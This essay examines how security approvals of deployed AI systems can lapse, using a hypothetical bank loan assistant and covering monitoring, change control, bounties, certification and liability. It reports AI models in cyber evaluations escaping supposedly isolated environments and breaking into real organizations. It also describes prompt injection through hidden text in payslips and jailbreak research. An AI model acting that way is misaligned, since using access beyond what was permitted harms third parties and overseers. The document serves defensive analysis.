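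Anthropic kept changing the safeguards after the model returned. In August it adjusted the biology filters so that they sent about 85% fewer requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the next version, Fable 5.1, may find software vulnerabilities for users but not write exploits for them. By September, the company was therefore permitting part of the behaviour that had led to the suspension in June. These changes don't necessarily make the models less safe, and Anthropic had said at launch that it hoped to narrow the filters. But the June tests of the biology filters covered a configuration that Anthropic has since replaced.

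If the bank had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have lost the assistant on a Friday evening even though its own approval was sound. Buying the same model through a second cloud company would not have helped. InfoCom quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia making this point and calling access to such models conditional infrastructure. If the bank had switched to another provider's model, it would have been running an assistant that its security team had never tested.

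### Test environments that were not isolated

Testing a model's hacking ability without its usual safeguards is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached real systems.

OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated", but its models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to a real organization's systems. The six runs affected three organizations.

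The machines were online, but Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access because it had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, which supplied the environment. The earliest incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed them until Anthropic's review in late July. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and notified the three organizations four days later.

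OpenAI had restricted its models' access as intended, but the restriction had a weakness that nobody knew about. Anthropic's environment lacked the restriction altogether. Both flaws were latent, because in both cases the written description of the environment was wrong from the start, but Anthropic's was much easier to find. Someone could have tried to open a public website from inside the environment before the first test. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

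The bank made the same kind of mistake with its "read-only" account. In all these cases, people relied on a description of the configuration that did not match the system they were running.

### Which failures become public

These cases can't be used to estimate how often approvals fail, because nobody knows how many AI systems companies have approved. Nobody counts the assistants that run without trouble either, since their owners have nothing to report. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", although they do show that the risk is real.

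Anthropic's review is the only case here with a known total number of runs. Reviewers identified incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate covers only one company's tests over a limited period and excludes any incidents the reviewers missed. It doesn't measure how often models misbehave when customers use them.

Public knowledge of these failures also depends on what companies choose to disclose. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the three organizations that Claude models broke into, and neither had noticed the break-in. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the incidents, they might never have become public. OpenAI described the ChatGPT Agent flaws after fixing them, in an article about its successful work with government testers. A company that found a similar flaw and couldn't fix it would have much less reason to disclose it.

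Companies that invite outside testers and publish the results will appear in more cases than companies that do neither. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the cases here, which may only mean that they look harder and disclose more. Successful attacks that nobody noticed are missing. Microsoft said that nobody had taken customer data through EchoLeak, but customers cannot check this themselves because Microsoft runs the service.

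## Controls on deployed AI systems and how far they are kept up

When a security approval fails, the harm depends largely on how soon someone notices and what the system can do in the meantime. Operators have controls for both, and most need continuing work. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organization RAND, sorts security controls into 15 families. All 15, including attack testing and checks on suppliers, apply while a system is in operation.

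### A record of the approved configuration

The bank can tell whether its assistant has left the approved configuration only if somebody recorded that configuration. The record would contain the exact model version and copies of the system prompt, filter settings, tool definitions and account permissions. For each file, the security team would also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. A program can recalculate the hashes every night and report any difference. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a chapter of a training course on AI and personal data, recommends hashes and a registry of model versions, so that staff can go back to an earlier version if an update is compromised.

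The nightly comparison catches changes to the system, including the ones administrators make while troubleshooting and then forget. The team can also find existing flaws that no one has noticed if it fills in the record from the running system instead of the design documents. Exporting the lookup account's actual permissions in January would have shown that it could write to one table.

The bank can't calculate a hash for a model that only the provider holds. It can ask for a fixed version by name, but some products don't let customers choose the model. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, selects the model automatically, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 widely used AI agents.

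*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching to each test result the configuration tested, an expiry date, and a list of the parts the result depends on. When a part changes, only the results that depend on it lapse. The March model update would have made the assistant's jailbreak test results lapse, but not the result for the database account. The expiry date covers cases where the system stays the same but attackers learn something new.

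Srivastava, an independent researcher, acknowledges that the method is untested. Its weak point is probably the list of dependencies. If the team forgot to list the filter's dependence on the model, it would keep trusting old filter results after the model changed.

### Rules for changes

The bank should write its rules for changes before anyone proposes one, because a developer who wants to release a feature soon has a reason to call it small. The rules sort changes into classes, each with its own required tests. A new interest rate in the lending rules might need only an entry in the record. A new model version would require the team to repeat the January attacks and try some new ones. Adding a tool that can write to customer records would need a new approval. Giving outside brokers access would need one too, even though the software would stay the same.

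*Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) suggests tying an AI agent's permissions to the evidence about it. After each change, the system should automatically identify which evidence is out of date and reduce the agent's permissions until someone replaces it. Britto works at Ericsson and is writing about agents that develop software. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has built the full system.

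The bank could still build a simple version, in which the assistant would lose its write access if the model version changed and nobody had rerun the tests. Officers who wanted that access back would press for the tests. Without such a rule, a delay in testing leaves the changed system running with all its permissions.

### Logs and what to look for in them

To monitor the assistant, the bank would log each request, the documents retrieved, the model version, every tool call and the reply. Automatic checks would flag suspicious cases. A person would read those and a random sample of the rest, because the checks only find what they were designed to find. The bank also has to decide who acts on an alarm.

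One request to a bank's AI system may leave logs with the model provider, on the bank's own servers and in the database. Practitioners at NIST workshops named scattered logs as an obstacle to monitoring, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). Others said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly.

Overall averages can hide a problem. The training course cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which overall accuracy did not reveal a large data shift caused by COVID-19, but a program designed to detect such shifts did. The bank could similarly compare this month's payslips with last year's. If many more of this month's contained text invisible on the page, the team would have a warning before any attack succeeded.

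### A worked example of an alarm

One harmful event, such as a summary that includes another customer's details, proves little if the bank already accepts that a few will happen. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, can be used to decide when there have been too many. For example, the bank might accept 1 harmful event in 1,000 tasks and fear that the rate has risen to 5 in 1,000.

The monitor's score starts at 1. Each harmful event multiplies it by 5, because a harmful event is five times as likely at the feared rate (0.5% of tasks) as at the accepted rate (0.1%). Each clean task multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996, because clean tasks are slightly less likely at the feared rate. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100.

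At the accepted rate, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1

so the average score stays at 1. If more than 1% of such monitors ever reached 100 and stopped there, the average would be above 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitoring goes on.

To estimate how long the alarm takes at the feared rate, Wald used logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. The alarm level becomes ln 100, or 4.605. A harmful event adds 1.6094, and a clean task subtracts 0.004012. The average gain per task is

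0.005 × 1.6094 − 0.995 × 0.004012 = 0.004055

Dividing 4.605 by 0.004055 gives about 1,140 tasks, with about six harmful events among them. The true average is somewhat longer because the last event usually takes the score past 100, and the approximation ignores the excess. At 4,000 questions a day, the bank would get its alarm within the first working day if something classified each reply immediately.

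By then about six customers' details would have leaked. More frequent failures would trigger the alarm sooner. If 1 task in 20 were harmful, the alarm would sound after about 60 tasks and three or four harmful events. It cannot sound before the third harmful event, because two can raise the score only to 25. This kind of monitoring limits harm but does not prevent the first cases. If even one event is unacceptable, such as a cancelled debt, the bank needs a control that blocks the action.

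The alarm also depends on the bank recognizing harmful events. If its checks caught only one in five, a true rate of 5 in 1,000 would be measured as 1 in 1,000, which is the accepted rate, and the alarm would probably never sound.

Another weakness is that the alarm comes late when a system works well for months and then gets worse. Clean tasks keep lowering the score, so after 10,000 tasks at the accepted rate it is typically close to zero. If the rate then rose to 5 in 1,000, the alarm would take about 7,000 tasks instead of 1,140. Engineers can fix this by never letting the score fall below 1, but this removes the 1% guarantee, because a monitor that keeps starting afresh will eventually sound a false alarm. With these numbers, that would happen every few tens of thousands of tasks, or roughly every two weeks at the bank. If staff get used to ignoring false alarms, they may ignore a real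 one.

### When to check

Monitoring is one of four kinds of check, and each is suited to different failures.

| Kind of check | Example at the bank | What it is most likely to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | Every January, the head of operations goes through the users, permissions and assumptions | Slow changes in how staff use the assistant |
| Continuous monitoring | The alarm described above | A rise in events that the checks can recognize |
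| Scheduled attack exercise | Every quarter, skilled testers spend a week trying to hijack the assistant | Latent flaws, and attacks invented since the approval |
| Reassessment after an event | Someone publishes a new prompt injection, and the team tries it the same day | One specific new threat |

If a system is reviewed only once a year, an attack published the day after a review could go untested until the next one. Checks triggered only by events depend on somebody hearing about the event. Participants in NIST's workshops had not settled how often to check, or whether to check on a schedule or in response to events. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another pointed out that outside evaluations are often one-off.

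An attack exercise can also test the monitoring, and Srivastava recommends having someone independent do this. The testers could hide a harmless instruction in a payslip and see whether anyone at the bank notices. If nobody does, a month with no incidents in the logs is weak evidence that there were no attacks.

### Reports from outsiders and bug bounties

Outsiders find flaws that a company's own testers miss, but they need somewhere to report them. The company publishes a contact address and states what research it permits. It then confirms each report, reproduces the problem, fixes it and tells affected customers. A bug bounty also pays the person who reported the flaw. These reporting programmes mainly help with latent flaws and new attacks, which a record of the configuration can't reveal.

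*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists AI bounties run by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but says current programmes have significant limitations. It cites measurements by Piao and colleagues showing that AI vendors' disclosure policies vary substantially in quality, scope and accessibility. A person who gets a chatbot to reveal a stranger's income may not know whether the company counts this as a security flaw. A participant in NIST's workshops said it was still unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability.

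The best evidence that bounties work comes from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, in which participants found universal jailbreaks before the company redesigned the filters. The tests show that a bounty can find serious flaws, but not how many real attacks it prevented, because there was no similar product without a bounty for comparison.

Bounties have also become harder to run. The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data-transfer program, ended its bounty in January 2026. The bounty platform Bugcrowd changed its policy to deal with "AI slop". *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites both announcements. AI tools can write a plausible report in seconds, but somebody still has to check whether the flaw exists. A small company could spend most of its security budget on these checks.

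### Reports that teach both sides

A report of a prompt injection usually contains the attack itself, so its readers could also use it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *What Victims Take Away*, using data from Tensor Trust, an online game. Players wrote instructions telling a language model to guard an account, and other players tried to talk the model into granting access. Each player could read every attack on their own account. The data cover 415,644 attacks on other players between June 2023 and February 2024, of which 7.9% succeeded.

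The records helped players defend themselves. Players who came back within a week of a failed defence changed that defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of attacks from the same family then fell by 24.5 percentage points against these players, relative to other defenders. But after an attack beat them, players also used it against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was only 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them.

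A bank's staff would be much less likely than the players to reuse an attack, since the game permitted and rewarded attacking. The models were from 2023. Players chose whether to change their defences, so other differences between players may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result matters for anyone who shares attack reports widely. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether companies could describe the technique without giving the full text, but a customer who receives only a description can't run the attack on their own system to see if it works.

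### Rapid updates to filters

Once a company knows about a jailbreak, it can update its filter to block similar ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works when the defenders have seen only one successful example of each type. It tested six types of jailbreak on three language models, each guarded by a filter that checks the user's message.

In the strongest method, another language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each type of jailbreak, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and on harmless messages. This cut the success rate of new attacks of the same type by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions, such as a request in Morse code when the filter had learned from other codes, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Harmless users got only slightly more refusals.

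The generated variations accounted for much of the benefit. When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations.

These are good results for so little evidence, but the experiment left out the hardest part of the job, which is detecting a successful jailbreak after the reply has gone out. Peng and colleagues assumed that someone would do this. They note that rapid response may be inadequate if a single reply can cause serious harm. They also prepared the modified attacks in advance, whereas real attackers could study the updated filter and look for a way around it.

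Later work supports the case for updating. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two automatic adaptive attacks defeated both static defences in the experiment. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates, each prompted by a confirmed new threat.

Retraining a filter to stop a new attack may take little effort. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that Meta's filter LlamaGuard needed 4 to 44 training steps to adapt to a new attack, with a median of 4, and that the paper's own filter adapted faster. The paper also tested whether its filter still handled familiar prompts properly after the updates. Operators should run the same check, because a retrained filter may start letting old attacks through. Detecting the attack and testing the new filter probably take much longer than the training.

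### Limited permissions and gradual rollout

Limited permissions reduce the damage from any failure. The bank would list every action the assistant can take, remove those that officers don't need, and set limits on the rest, such as 20 address changes an hour. The database should enforce these limits, because a hijacked model may ignore limits set only in the system prompt.

Gradual rollout is mainly useful against bad updates. The bank would give a new version to 5% of its officers, watch the results for a week or two, and then extend it in steps. With the Wald alarm, this would not reduce the number of harmful events much. The alarm would still sound after about six of them, but that would take about six days instead of a few hours.

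The benefit is much greater when problems take longer to discover. Suppose leaks occur at the feared rate and the bank learns of them only from a complaint two days later. By then, about 40 leaks would have occurred if the new version were answering all 4,000 daily questions, compared with about two if it were answering 200 a day.

A staged rollout that starts with a small group may still miss failures that depend on unusual use. If the first 5% of users all work at one branch, they may never receive a payslip in Polish. An attacker can also wait until the rollout is complete.

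### Rollback and shutdown

To roll back, the bank needs a stored copy of the last approved configuration, a tested way to switch to it, and somebody with the authority to switch. A rollback works well against a bad update but not against a latent flaw, because the older versions contain the flaw too. The previous version may also have a vulnerability that the update fixed, or the provider may have withdrawn the old model. A rollback also doesn't undo changes to data. If the assistant has altered 50 customer records, someone has to find and correct them, and nobody can retrieve details that have leaked.

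If there is no safe version to return to, the bank has to shut the assistant down or remove its tools. The training course suggests taking a compromised model offline or switching to a safe backup model, which the bank would need to have tested and approved beforehand. The bank should also decide who may shut the assistant down outside working hours, and check that officers can still process applications without it. Otherwise managers will hesitate to act while the harm continues.

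### What operators cannot control

Developers that publish a model's weights give up most of these controls over it. One participant in NIST's workshops said such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A company that runs its own copy can still monitor and stop that copy. Unlike with a hosted service, nobody can change the model without the company's knowledge.

Customers of hosted services depend on what their suppliers tell them. Workshop participants said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before switching them on. The bank can demand a contract clause requiring notice of changes, though a large provider may refuse a small customer. Staff can also bypass the controls completely by using an AI service on a personal account. Strict limits on the approved assistant may encourage this, so the bank should ask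 officers which tasks the limits prevent.

Logs create a privacy problem, because a full log of the loan assistant would contain payslips, debts and letters about illness. The bank could mask names and account numbers, restrict access and delete entries after a few months. But if it doesn't keep the text of the payslips, investigators may be unable to find the hidden line that hijacked the assistant. Masking names is also not always enough. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that the times and details of an agent's actions could help outsiders identify its user. They also cite a warning that companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without the consent of the people in them, which would make it harder to warn others about an attack.

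### Surveys of practice

There is much more advice about these controls than evidence of how many operators use them. The report by Rao and colleagues draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, which adds up to 216, although the reported total is over 250. In the largest workshop, about 84 people identified as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems, and they could choose more than one role.

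Participants in the NIST workshops complained of a lack of trusted standards, high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and weak incentives. One said that customers have no reason to pay for monitoring unless they want it. Others asked who should do the monitoring and who should fix the problems it finds. NIST chose the invited experts for their knowledge of the subject, and the report gives no figures for how common each problem is. The workshops are therefore good evidence that these problems exist, but they can't show what share of companies monitor their systems badly.

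*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is more systematic. Staufer and colleagues read the public documentation of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025 and recorded 45 facts about each. Some of the results concern the controls described here:

| Finding | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Documentation describes a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |
| Agent acts autonomously, with no documented way to stop it | 4 of 30 |
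| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 of 30 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programme | 18 of 30 |
| Documented isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 of 30 |
| No published results of internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |

Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not individually. A bank with ten agents on such a platform might hesitate to stop a faulty one because that would also stop the other nine.

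Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty because the researchers found no public information. Entries were most often empty for business agents, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. This is worrying for a bank, which is more likely to buy a business agent. But a control may still exist where the entry is empty, since a supplier may describe it only to paying customers. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

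A filled entry in the index is limited evidence too, because the researchers did not test the agents. A documented stop button may fail to cancel a payment that the agent has already started. Reports to a disclosure programme may go unanswered for months. The index also describes products using their developers' accounts, so it can't show whether customers read their logs or rerun tests after an update. To find that out, researchers would have to visit a random sample of organizations, compare each running system with the approved record, and set off an alarm to see whether anyone responds.

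## What should be approved: the release, the running system or the developer

The bank's security team approved the loan assistant in January. By June the assistant had a different model, a new tool and a supposedly read-only account that could write to a table. One response is to make the decision before release stricter. Another is to let an approval lapse when its conditions are no longer met. A third is to approve the company instead of its products. Some security researchers distrust certificates altogether.

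### Approving the release

A flaw found before release delays the developer, but after release it may cause customers to lose data that nobody can retrieve. The developer also has the most reason to fix a flaw before release, because it can't sell the product until it does. Once customers depend on the product, taking it offline for repairs costs money every day.

People who favour this approach also want the company to carry the burden of proof. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, quotes three advocacy groups that want companies to prove beforehand that their products are not harmful, rather than leave under-resourced agencies or injured users to prove harm. OpenAI told NTIA that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. The research group SaferAI wanted most of the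 risk assessment to happen before training, because a model can be dangerous during training. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of SaferAI's argument, since the models that carried it out were still being tested.

The usual objection is that a review before release comes too early to establish much. The Center for Democracy and Technology told NTIA that such a review may not show how a system behaves once people use it in particular settings. Startups and their allies also objected that licences would protect established companies from competition.

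Supporters can accept the first point and still want the review, because a decision can be worth making even if it doesn't hold for long. They can partly answer the second by proposing licences for only the few most capable models, so that a recipe website's chatbot wouldn't need one. Their case is strongest for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies, and weaker for hosted models, which the provider can still switch off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

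### Approving the running system

An approval could also state what would make it invalid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this live certification. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate pending review.

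Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to watch continuously for changes in the model's behaviour or settings.

The proposal also has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. They don't describe how safe the system is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

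| Level | What auditors do | Length and rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system through its programming interface and mostly trust the company's statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
| AAL-2 | Interview staff, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that customers get the model they audited | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
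| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Look for deliberate cheating, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI systems and might get business from the plan. Nobody has tested whether assessments at higher levels would find more flaws. The Common Criteria's assurance levels had almost no correlation with the number of flaws later made public.

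Srivastava's register of evidence, mentioned earlier, works out which test results a change affects. Its default rules depend on the size of the change and on how much the result relies on the changed part:

| Reliance on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A person checks that the result still holds | Rerun the test | The result no longer counts |
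| Relevant | No effect | A person checks | Rerun the test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | A person checks |

While a test awaits a rerun, the old result can support the existing approval until a deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more power. If a result no longer counts, the claim it supported becomes unresolved. While a claim about serious harm is unresolved, the system can't have full approval and may run only under restrictions, including a proven control outside the model that prevents the harm.

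These rules partly deal with forgotten dependencies, because a result with no listed dependencies needs a rerun after any change larger than a patch. They don't help if dependencies are listed but one is missing. Unlike the Common Criteria rules, the register also doesn't add up small changes.

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes giving approvals legal force. An authority would score each use of a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every score would need to reach a threshold, so high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. A system that passed would get an expiring, digitally signed certificate that an insurer or a hospital could check automatically. The authority could revoke the certificate after a serious incident, or if the evidence proved false, the system changed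 beyond its approved scope, or regulators raised the thresholds.

The paper reports no trial of the scheme, and the scores could look more exact than the evidence behind them. It is unclear why a system that resists most prompt injections should score, say, 71 for control rather than 62. Saparning also lists "economic rents" among the strategic advantages of controlling such a scheme, which is worrying because the gatekeeper is supposed to be neutral.

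A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Zheng and colleagues suggest updating safety cases with evidence from use, which can strengthen, challenge or invalidate their claims. Suppose the bank claims that its filter catches hidden text in payslips. If testers plant 50 hidden lines and the filter catches them all, this strengthens the claim. If applicants start sending photographs of payslips instead of PDFs, the old test results may no longer apply, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. If one hidden line gets through, this disproves any claim that the filter catches all hidden text.

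All these proposals depend on somebody noticing that a condition has failed and acting on it. If certificates lapsed with every update, customers might learn to ignore the lapses. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting, and Srivastava's rules would leave many results in force. Limiting lapses in this way works well for a database account, which has clear limits that the bank can test separately. It works less well for the language model, because most of the evidence about the assistant's behaviour depends on the model.

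### Approving the developer

If a developer updates its model every few weeks, an auditor who takes three months will certify a version customers no longer use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to consider the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. The company's best-known product may be well guarded while an internal tool has broader permissions. Thieves who copy the model's weights can run it without the filters the auditors tested.

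ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organizations manage their AI work, and they can be certified against it. Srivastava points out that such standards specify what an organization should achieve and govern, but not how to use test results to reach a decision about a particular system.

A more technical option is to certify the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn a developer's change into a running product. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper on military systems, where the hardware may last for decades while the software has to change within days. They want pipelines to produce certification evidence as part of normal work, and certifiers to re-examine only the arguments that a change affects. This requires separate modules with documented interfaces, and they don't expect a demonstration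 until 2027 to 2029.

At the bank, a certified pipeline might run a set of attacks whenever a developer edited the system prompt, and block the new version if too many succeeded. A certifier could submit a deliberately weakened version to see whether the pipeline stopped it. A pipeline that passed this check would still test only for the attacks someone had put into it.

Saparning objects that ISO certification can show that a company followed the right procedures, but not that a particular system should be allowed to run in a particular place. LiteLLM was advertising an ISO 27001 certificate when attackers published malicious versions of its software.

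People who want to approve developers can reply that product certification didn't reveal the ROCA vulnerability either, and that a company's procedures affect how quickly it notices and repairs a flaw. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson lists the development process and the people who run it among the possible grounds for confidence in a system, along with failure statistics and breach reports.

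This reply is reasonable, but it applies better to cars than to language models. Carmakers know procedures that reliably produce good brakes, but no AI developer has a procedure that reliably produces a model that resists jailbreaks. An AI developer's certificate is therefore better evidence that the developer will respond well to a new attack than that its model will resist one.

The United States may get an authority that supervises developers in this way. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all frontier developers with the force of law. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organization or that its rules would be stifling.

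### Distrusting certificates

Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and evaluation*, warn that certification can easily become "security theatre", which reassures customers or regulators without providing real security. Moore, in the lecture slides *Economics*, blames the fact that vendors pay for their own Common Criteria evaluations, which lets them shop around for a convenient laboratory. A laboratory known for finding problems may then lose business to one that finds fewer, even if nobody at either is dishonest.

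Certificates can also attract dishonest applicants. Moore cites Edelman's study of TRUSTe, a seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4% distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. This is probably because dishonest sites have more to gain from looking trustworthy, so they apply more often if the checks are weak.

Another danger is that buyers stop checking for themselves. A purchasing manager has a good excuse if a certified product fails, but may be blamed if an uncertified one fails, even if they tested it carefully.

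Critics of certificates would rather change who pays for failures. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes the argument that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't bear the full cost of failure. If a developer had to compensate everyone its product harmed, it would have a financial reason to test after an update, and regulators wouldn't have to define which changes are material. Compulsory incident reports would let buyers compare products by how often they fail.

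Liability depends on victims knowing they were harmed. A loan applicant whose income leaked may never find out, or may be unable to prove which system leaked it. The company might also be unable to pay, and compensation can't make leaked information private again.

Incident reports would help some victims discover what happened, and compulsory insurance would provide money to pay them. But an insurer would want to know how risky an assistant was before covering it, and would probably ask for an audit. This would bring certificates back, although the insurer would lose money if the auditor was too lenient. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes another combination, proposed by Ball, in which private bodies licensed by the federal government would set standards that affect a developer's liability when customers misuse its models.

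### Defining a material change

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody agrees on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new certification. Financial auditors, by contrast, have thresholds for how large an error in a company's accounts must be to matter.

One option is to measure behaviour. Suppose 1% of the bank's test attacks succeed against the old model, and the bank decides that a rise to 2% would be material. It would need about 2,300 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the rates were 10% and 20%, about 200 attacks on each would be enough. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate therefore takes more attacks when the original rate is lower.

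The answer also depends on which attacks the bank chooses, as OpenAI's mixed results for GPT-5.5 showed. A definition based on a fixed test is still useful because people can apply it consistently, but a change below the threshold may be harmful.

If each release needs approval, someone has to decide which updates count as releases. Approving the developer instead mostly avoids that decision, and under a liability system it falls to whoever would have to pay for a mistake.

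### Urgent patches

One commenter told NTIA that licensing could delay even fixing errors in products in use. Common Criteria customers already face this problem.

An approver could avoid the delay by letting security fixes go out at once and requiring tests within, say, five days, while new functions waited for approval. This would resemble FedRAMP's emergency rule and Srivastava's distinction between keeping an approval and expanding it.

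Even an urgent fix to a language model, though, can affect how it answers harmless questions. Developers would also have an incentive to describe ordinary updates as urgent fixes. I think the exception is still worth having for a flaw that attackers are already using, provided the developer can return to the old version if the fix turns out to be worse.

### Paying for repeated tests

A developer that released a model every month and had each one audited at AAL-1 would pay about $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year, by the estimates above. The largest developers could easily afford this. Brundage and colleagues concede that small startups might give up on launching products if they had to pay for even a basic audit.

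Brundage and colleagues also worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit. In other industries, auditors often can't take more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. That is hard in frontier AI, where there are only a few clients. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or large customers in regulated industries could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one of these alternatives because there is little evidence about how well they work, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026.

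The payment problem affects certificates for developers as well as certificates for products. It might be worse for developer certificates, because a developer needs only one auditor for the whole company, and losing the developer would mean losing a very large client.

### Withdrawing approval from a widely used system

The threat of revocation is useful only if someone would carry it out. Saparning would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorization, so that no single body could block the decision. But the paper gives no example of an authority that switched off an AI system that millions of people relied on.

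The US government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after launch, when few customers could have come to depend on it. Estonia suspended 760,000 ID cards, but only after nine months and with a remote update available. Common Criteria certificates have mostly stayed in force after a flaw became known. These cases suggest that officials are most willing to withdraw approval when a product is new or a repair is ready.

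Smaller penalties would be easier to use. An authority could forbid new customers, or stop an assistant from changing records but still let it answer questions. Expiry dates also help, because the approval ends unless an official renews it. But that official would face the same pressure from customers, and might renew a weak approval to avoid a shutdown.

Insurers can refuse to renew cover rather than order a shutdown. Saparning expects this to make uncertified systems commercially unusable. If every hospital in a country used the same model, though, the government would probably find a way to keep it running without insurance.

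### The loan assistant under each approach

| Approach | March: the provider replaces the model | May: the bank adds a tool that changes records |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the release | The provider gets its new model approved; the bank reviews the assistant again before switching | The bank completes a new review before any officer uses the tool |
| Approve the running system | The jailbreak results lapse, but the database result stands | The old approval doesn't cover the tool, and outdated results can't support it |
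| Approve the developer | The bank checks that the provider's certificate is current | The bank's own procedures need approval, because it built the tool |
| Rely on liability and incident reports | The bank decides what to test, and its contract makes the provider pay for harm from an undisclosed change | The bank pays if the tool alters a debt wrongly, and its insurer may insist on a confirmation screen |

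All four approaches give the bank a reason to do more work in May, but they differ more on what it should do in March. A new review before switching would be the most cautious choice, but it is possible only if the provider keeps the old model available. Checking that the provider has a current certificate would take the least work, but it would not show whether the new model follows instructions hidden in payslips.

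Under Srivastava's rules, if the bank classifies the March update as minor, officers can keep using the assistant until the deadline for new jailbreak tests. If the bank classifies it as major, the old results stop counting immediately, and the bank may have to restrict the assistant that day. In either case, the bank would have to finish the March tests before using them to justify the May tool.

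US regulators may not settle the question for an American bank. Srivastava notes that the April 2026 US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. The bank would have to choose its own rule, preferably before the provider announces the next update.
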